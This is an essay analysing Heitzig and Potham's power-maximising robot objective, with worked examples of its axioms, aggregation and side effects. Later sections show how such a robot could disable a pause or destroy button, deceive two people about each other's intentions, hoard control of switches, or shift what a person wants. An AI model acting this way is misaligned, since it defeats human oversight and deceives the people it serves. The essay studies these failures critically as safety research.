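The third axiom gives the robot more reason to improve a person's chances of doing things that are already fairly easy than things that are nearly impossible, and someone with a disability might well want the opposite. Suppose Ruth is in her bedroom and has a 90% chance of getting to the kitchen if she wants to, 50% for the garden and 10% for her sister's house. Ignoring delay, her power is 1.05 bits. If the robot grits the path, her chance of getting to the garden rises to 90% and her power to 1.40 bits. If it instead arranges a lift that raises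 her chance of getting to her sister's house from 10% to 50%, her power rises to only 1.21 bits, although the probability rises by the same 40 points.

Under the first axiom, a person's measured power depends on how the goals are listed. If the list contains "garden" and "tea", and Ruth can attain both, locking the garden door reduces her power by 1 bit. If it contains "garden" and tea in each of ten different cups, locking the door reduces her power by only 0.14 bits. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that a list can split some goals into many more variants than others, and suggests making every state of the world a goal instead. But then the prisoner with a thousand light switches has 1,000 bits again. In one-step worlds, goal-based power is always at least as high as empowerment if every outcome is its own goal, the person never errs and $\zeta=1$. So the new measure ignores trivial options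 only if the designers leave them off the list. Heitzig and Potham hope that a language model could supply the list from general knowledge of what people want, so that the robot would at least not have to study Ruth in particular.

### Power in a population

To combine the power of several people, the robot calculates present aggregate power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $h$ runs over people and $\xi>0$ sets how strongly the measure favours those with the least power. Each person's term shrinks as her power grows, so someone with very little power dominates the sum. With $\xi=1$, if Ruth has 3 bits and Sam has 1, then $P=-\log_2(0.125+0.5)=0.68$. If both have 2 bits, $P=1$. The robot prefers the equal split because $P$ is higher, even though the total is 4 bits in both cases.

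The robot can still take from one person to give to another, but under stricter terms than a plain sum would set. If Ruth and Sam each have 20 certain options, taking one from Ruth is worthwhile at $\xi=1$ only if Sam gains at least two. If Sam already has 40, he must gain at least five. A bystander's loss counts for less when he starts with more power. If moving a box would take Sam from 2 bits to 1 and Ruth from 1 bit to 2.5, the robot moves it.

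The measure gives special protection to a person's last choice between two options. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and $\xi=2$. Their contributions add up to $4\times 0.25=1$. If the robot takes one person's last bit, her contribution alone rises to 1, so the sum is above 1 however much the other three gain. In general, if $k\leq 2^\xi-1$, no gain to $k$ others who start at 1 bit can make up for the loss.

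This protection weakens as the population grows. With four others instead of three, the robot could take her last bit if it raised each of them from 1 bit to more than 2. To protect one person against a million others who start at 1 bit, $\xi$ would have to be about 20, and the robot would then focus almost entirely on whoever was worst off. *A Fair Objective* concedes that its aversion to inequality may look extreme and defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

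### Power over time

The long-term aggregate extends the same idea to later moments and to uncertainty about them:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big],\qquad D=\sum_{k\geq 0}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

$D$ adds up a term for every step from now on, and a step's term is larger when people have less power. $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, $\eta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises uneven power over time, and $\rho>0$ sets how strongly it penalises uncertainty. For example, with $\eta=\rho=1$, $\gamma_r=0.9$ and two steps, $L$ is 0.80 if aggregate power is 3 bits at the first step and 1 bit at the second. If it is 2 bits at both, $L$ is 1.07. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore or reward unevenness and uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose formulas that penalise both because they want a robot that avoids them.

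Every further day adds a positive term to the sum, so it lowers $L$ even if Ruth has plenty of power that day. If the calculation stopped at her death, then at $\gamma_r=0.99$ one last step with 0 bits of power would give $L=0$, while living on indefinitely with 2 bits would give −4.6. The robot would then have reason to prefer her death. Designers can avoid this by treating death as a lasting state without power. Heitzig and Potham do something similar in their examples, where a coma or the robot's destruction lasts for ever.

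### Maximising softly

The robot does not always take the action with the highest score. It chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)},\qquad Q(a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term power the robot expects after $a$, in bits, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it favours better actions. At $\beta_r=5$, an action that is 1 bit better than its only alternative is 32 times as likely. At $\beta_r=1$ it is twice as likely.

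Any measure of power will miss something that matters, and an agent that pushes the measure as high as possible may sacrifice whatever the measure misses. Soft maximisation, in which the agent favours higher scores without always seeking the highest, is meant to reduce this risk. A softer agent also explores more, which can improve its model of the world.

This protection works only when plans have similar scores. If a modelling error makes a harmful plan look 20 bits better than the rest, a robot with $\beta_r=5$ will choose it almost every time. Softness also introduces mistakes. If the robot has one good action and 1,000 bad ones, each 10 bits worse, then at $\beta_r=1$ it picks a bad one about half the time. Heitzig and Potham discuss a similar danger, in which the robot has a small chance of operating a switch that destroys the world. They suggest that the robot use a low $\beta_r$ when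 planning, so that it expects to make many errors later, and a higher one when acting.

### Short menus, second questions and labelled buttons

A robot that maximises empowerment would offer Ruth as many options as it could. With goal-based power, a long menu can hurt her, because the model predicts that she will sometimes pick the wrong item. Let her be $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item. The best number of items is then about

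$$k^*\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

At $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, that is 19.

The best menu length depends on $\zeta$ as well as on her errors. At $\zeta=1$ it has no limit. At $\zeta=2$ the best menu has 19 items, and she gets what she wants only 53% of the time. With 6 items she would succeed 80% of the time, but the robot scores this menu at 1.94 bits and the longer one at 2.40. Many people would find a robot that chose the longer menu exasperating. The best length also varies widely with the estimate of her reliability, $\beta$. Heitzig and Potham suggest values from about 3 to 7 for typical people, which puts the best menu anywhere between 19 items and nearly 1,100.

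Ruth's mistakes also explain why the robot asks her to confirm an order. If she errs 10% of the time, it asks once. In the 2025 version of the example it asks twice, because the earlier formula left out the discount for the round in which she finally gives a consistent answer, so extra questions in that round carried no penalty. The corrected capability is 0.891 if the robot doesn't ask for confirmation, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. Under the corrected formula, the robot doesn't ask if she errs 1% of the time and asks twice if she errs 30% of the time. At 50% it doesn't ask, because her confirmations carry no information.

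Commitments come from a different part of the model, Ruth's expectations about what the robot will do. Say the robot has two buttons and can bring tea or post a letter, but not both.

| What the robot does | Ruth's power with $\zeta=2$ |
|---|---|
| It brings tea without waiting for her. | 0 bits |
| It reacts to unlabelled buttons, so she has to guess. | −1 bit |
| It labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels. | 1 bit |

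The robot labels the buttons although it has no idea which task she wants. With many tasks and few buttons, it would group similar tasks and give each group a button.

The 2025 version assumes that Ruth expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. The 2026 version assumes only that she thinks any action the robot hasn't ruled out is possible, and it proves that the robot then does at least as well by committing to what it would have done anyway.

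### How much of this is established?

Some of the expected behaviours rest on proofs about toy models, and others on little more than a guess.

| Behaviour | Support | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting menus | Derivation | One person, one choice, errors spread evenly over the wrong items |
| Asking for confirmation | Derivation, solved numerically | Two tasks, a fixed error rate, a robot that values only present power |
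| Making commitments | Proof | One perfectly rational person, a robot that maximises fully |
| Allowing a pause but preventing destruction | Approximations and a numerical simulation | One person who presses each button with a fixed probability |
| Following social norms | Worked example in 2025, called a hypothesis in 2026 | Drivers choosing a side of the road |
| Splitting resources equally | Derivation in 2025, called a hypothesis in 2026 | Two people whose power doesn't rise too steeply with resources |
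| Teaching skills and settling conflicts fairly | Intuition | None |

The results on commitments and on pausing assume a robot that maximises fully, but the proposed robot maximises softly. None of the results shows that the behaviours would still occur together in one complicated world.

The 2025 paper contains the only experiment. It placed a robot and a simulated person in a small grid, where a locked door blocked the person's way to her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so that she could pass. Heitzig and Potham fairly call this a proof of concept. They report no comparison with a robot that infers goals or maximises bits of empowerment, and the task has no bystander, no off switch and no conflict between present and future power. The 2026 paper adds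 theory but no experiments.

### The pause button and the destroy button

In the pause example, a pause button gives Ruth one extra goal, because she can now choose whether the robot runs, but she can attain fewer goals while it is paused, because she loses its help. If she can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot leaves the button working when the chance that she pauses it at any step is below about 1 in 11, and otherwise disables it. (*A Fair Objective* describes the 100 and 90 as powers, but its calculations treat them as numbers of goals.)

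That threshold falls as the robot becomes more useful. If Ruth could attain 1,000 goals with its help and still only 90 without it, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 10,000. A very capable robot would therefore accept a pause button only if she hardly ever pressed it, even though very capable robots are the ones people would most want to be able to pause.

A destroy button is worse for the robot's score because the human would permanently lose the robot's help if she pressed it. With 100 and 90 goals and $\gamma_r=0.99$, the robot leaves the button working only if the chance of her pressing it is below roughly one in a thousand at each step.

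The robot resists being switched off because it calculates that Ruth would have less power without it, not because it values its own survival. It assumes that its help is real, but people want an off switch largely in case that assumption is wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest two hedges. Designers could make the robot assume that it may stop working at any step, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. They could also make it assume that it may become corrupted and start to minimise human power, which might lead it to leave people better able to stop it. Nobody has yet tested either hedge.

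### Lies, spare switches and wishful thinking

*A Fair Objective* lists manipulation among the possible side effects, and the 2025 paper gives a worked example. Ruth and Sam each decide whether to insist on using the kitchen or to give way. If both give way, each has a 75% chance of getting what they want. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 33% chance. If both insist, each has a 17% chance. Each therefore does best by giving way if the other insists and insisting if the other gives way. If both correctly predict what the other will do, one ends up with a 100% chance and the other with 33%.

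The robot can do better by its own measure if it tells each of them that the other will insist. Both then give way, and each has a 75% chance. At $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$, aggregate power rises from −3.3 to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham remark that the better outcome might justify the deception, but they also propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. People who learned of the deception would soon stop believing the robot, but the example covers only one decision and so leaves this out.

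The robot may also gain power without seeking it. For example, it might open a series of boxes, each with ten switches that control parts of the world. In each box, Ruth can read the labels on three switches and the robot can read the other seven. The robot gives her the three she can use and keeps the rest, because handing them over would waste time. After ten boxes, she controls 30 switches and the robot controls 70. An AI that does research could end up in the same position if people understood only some of its findings. *A Fair Objective* calls it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power rises too. It becomes a problem if the robot's model of human power turns out to be wrong, because by then the robot controls most of the switches.

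The measure depends on the accuracy of that model. A robot that overestimates Ruth's strength will count a heavy door as one she can open. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and that the same could happen with the list of goals or the level of detail. They consider independent attempts to break the whole approach the most important next step.

Ruth's promise to spend every Sunday with her sister also remains a problem. The 2025 paper analyses a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. If the person could attain 100 goals while awake and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot offers the pill only if the chance of her taking it at each step is below about one in a million. The same calculation applies to any irreversible choice that leaves her with one attainable goal, so the robot would offer the option of a lifelong vow with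 that effect only under the same condition, however good her reasons for making it.

### Control as a limit on another goal

Another repair is to give the robot an ordinary task and use human power only to rule out harmful ways of doing it. *A Fair Objective* suggests a robot that helps its user by goal inference but may take only actions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\leq\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

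The right-hand side is what the score would be if everyone's aggregate power stayed at its present level forever, and lower scores are better. A robot under this rule has no reason to keep Ruth in the town square, because extra power above the limit does not improve its score.

The rule as written is very strict, however. Suppose Ruth lives alone and has eight attainable goals. She wants to go to the cinema, which would leave her with one attainable goal for a single step, after which she would have eight again. With $\gamma_r=0.99$ and $\eta=\xi=1$, the limit is 12.5 and the trip scores 13.4, so the robot may not take her. It could take her only if the trip also increased her power later. If her power will decline with age whatever the robot does, there may be no action that satisfies the rule. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that such a limit may be impossible to meet. Some slack would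 help, but somebody would have to decide how much future power Ruth may give up for a trip to the cinema.

Comparing each action with a baseline, such as the robot doing nothing, would remove the problem with age. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, makes this comparison. The agent pursues its task but receives a penalty for changing its own ability, not people's, to achieve other goals. If Ruth's robot pushes a box against Sam's door, it can still do everything it could do before, so it receives little or no penalty for trapping him. A limit based on human power would count Sam's loss. But a penalty on changes in the robot's own abilities would discourage it from collecting switches, which the human-power measure ignores. Designers could use both limits, since they cover different risks.

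### Mixing in what Ruth wants

The starting hypothesis of *A Fair Objective* is that a robot can be both safe and useful without any beliefs about what people want. Its conclusion also considers a middle way. The robot would begin with no idea of Ruth's goals, learn about them from what she does, and weight each goal by its current probability $p_t(g)$:

$$I_{\text{mix}}(s)=\log_2\sum_g p_t(g)\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

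If all goals are equally likely, this measure differs from the original only by a constant, so the robot behaves as before. As it learns, it gives more weight to the goals she seems to have. Designers could also make it gradually forget what it has learned, so that it remains ready for her to change her mind. A robot that learns quickly and never forgets is an ordinary goal-inferring assistant, while one that never learns purely empowers her.

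The mixture solves the problem of the roses. After a week of talk about roses, it puts most of the weight on the garden centre, so the robot books the taxi to the village instead of the town. The mixture could also help with her promise if the robot learned that she wanted most to be there for her sister. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the mixture.

It also brings back an incentive for the robot to change what Ruth wants, and this incentive grows as the robot gives more weight to her wishes. Suppose she is equally likely to want tea, which she can always have, and the garden, which she can reach half the time. Inside the logarithm, her score at $\zeta=2$ is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.25=0.625$. If the robot persuades her to want only tea, the score rises to 1. Under the original measure, the robot would gain nothing by this, because both goals count whichever she has.
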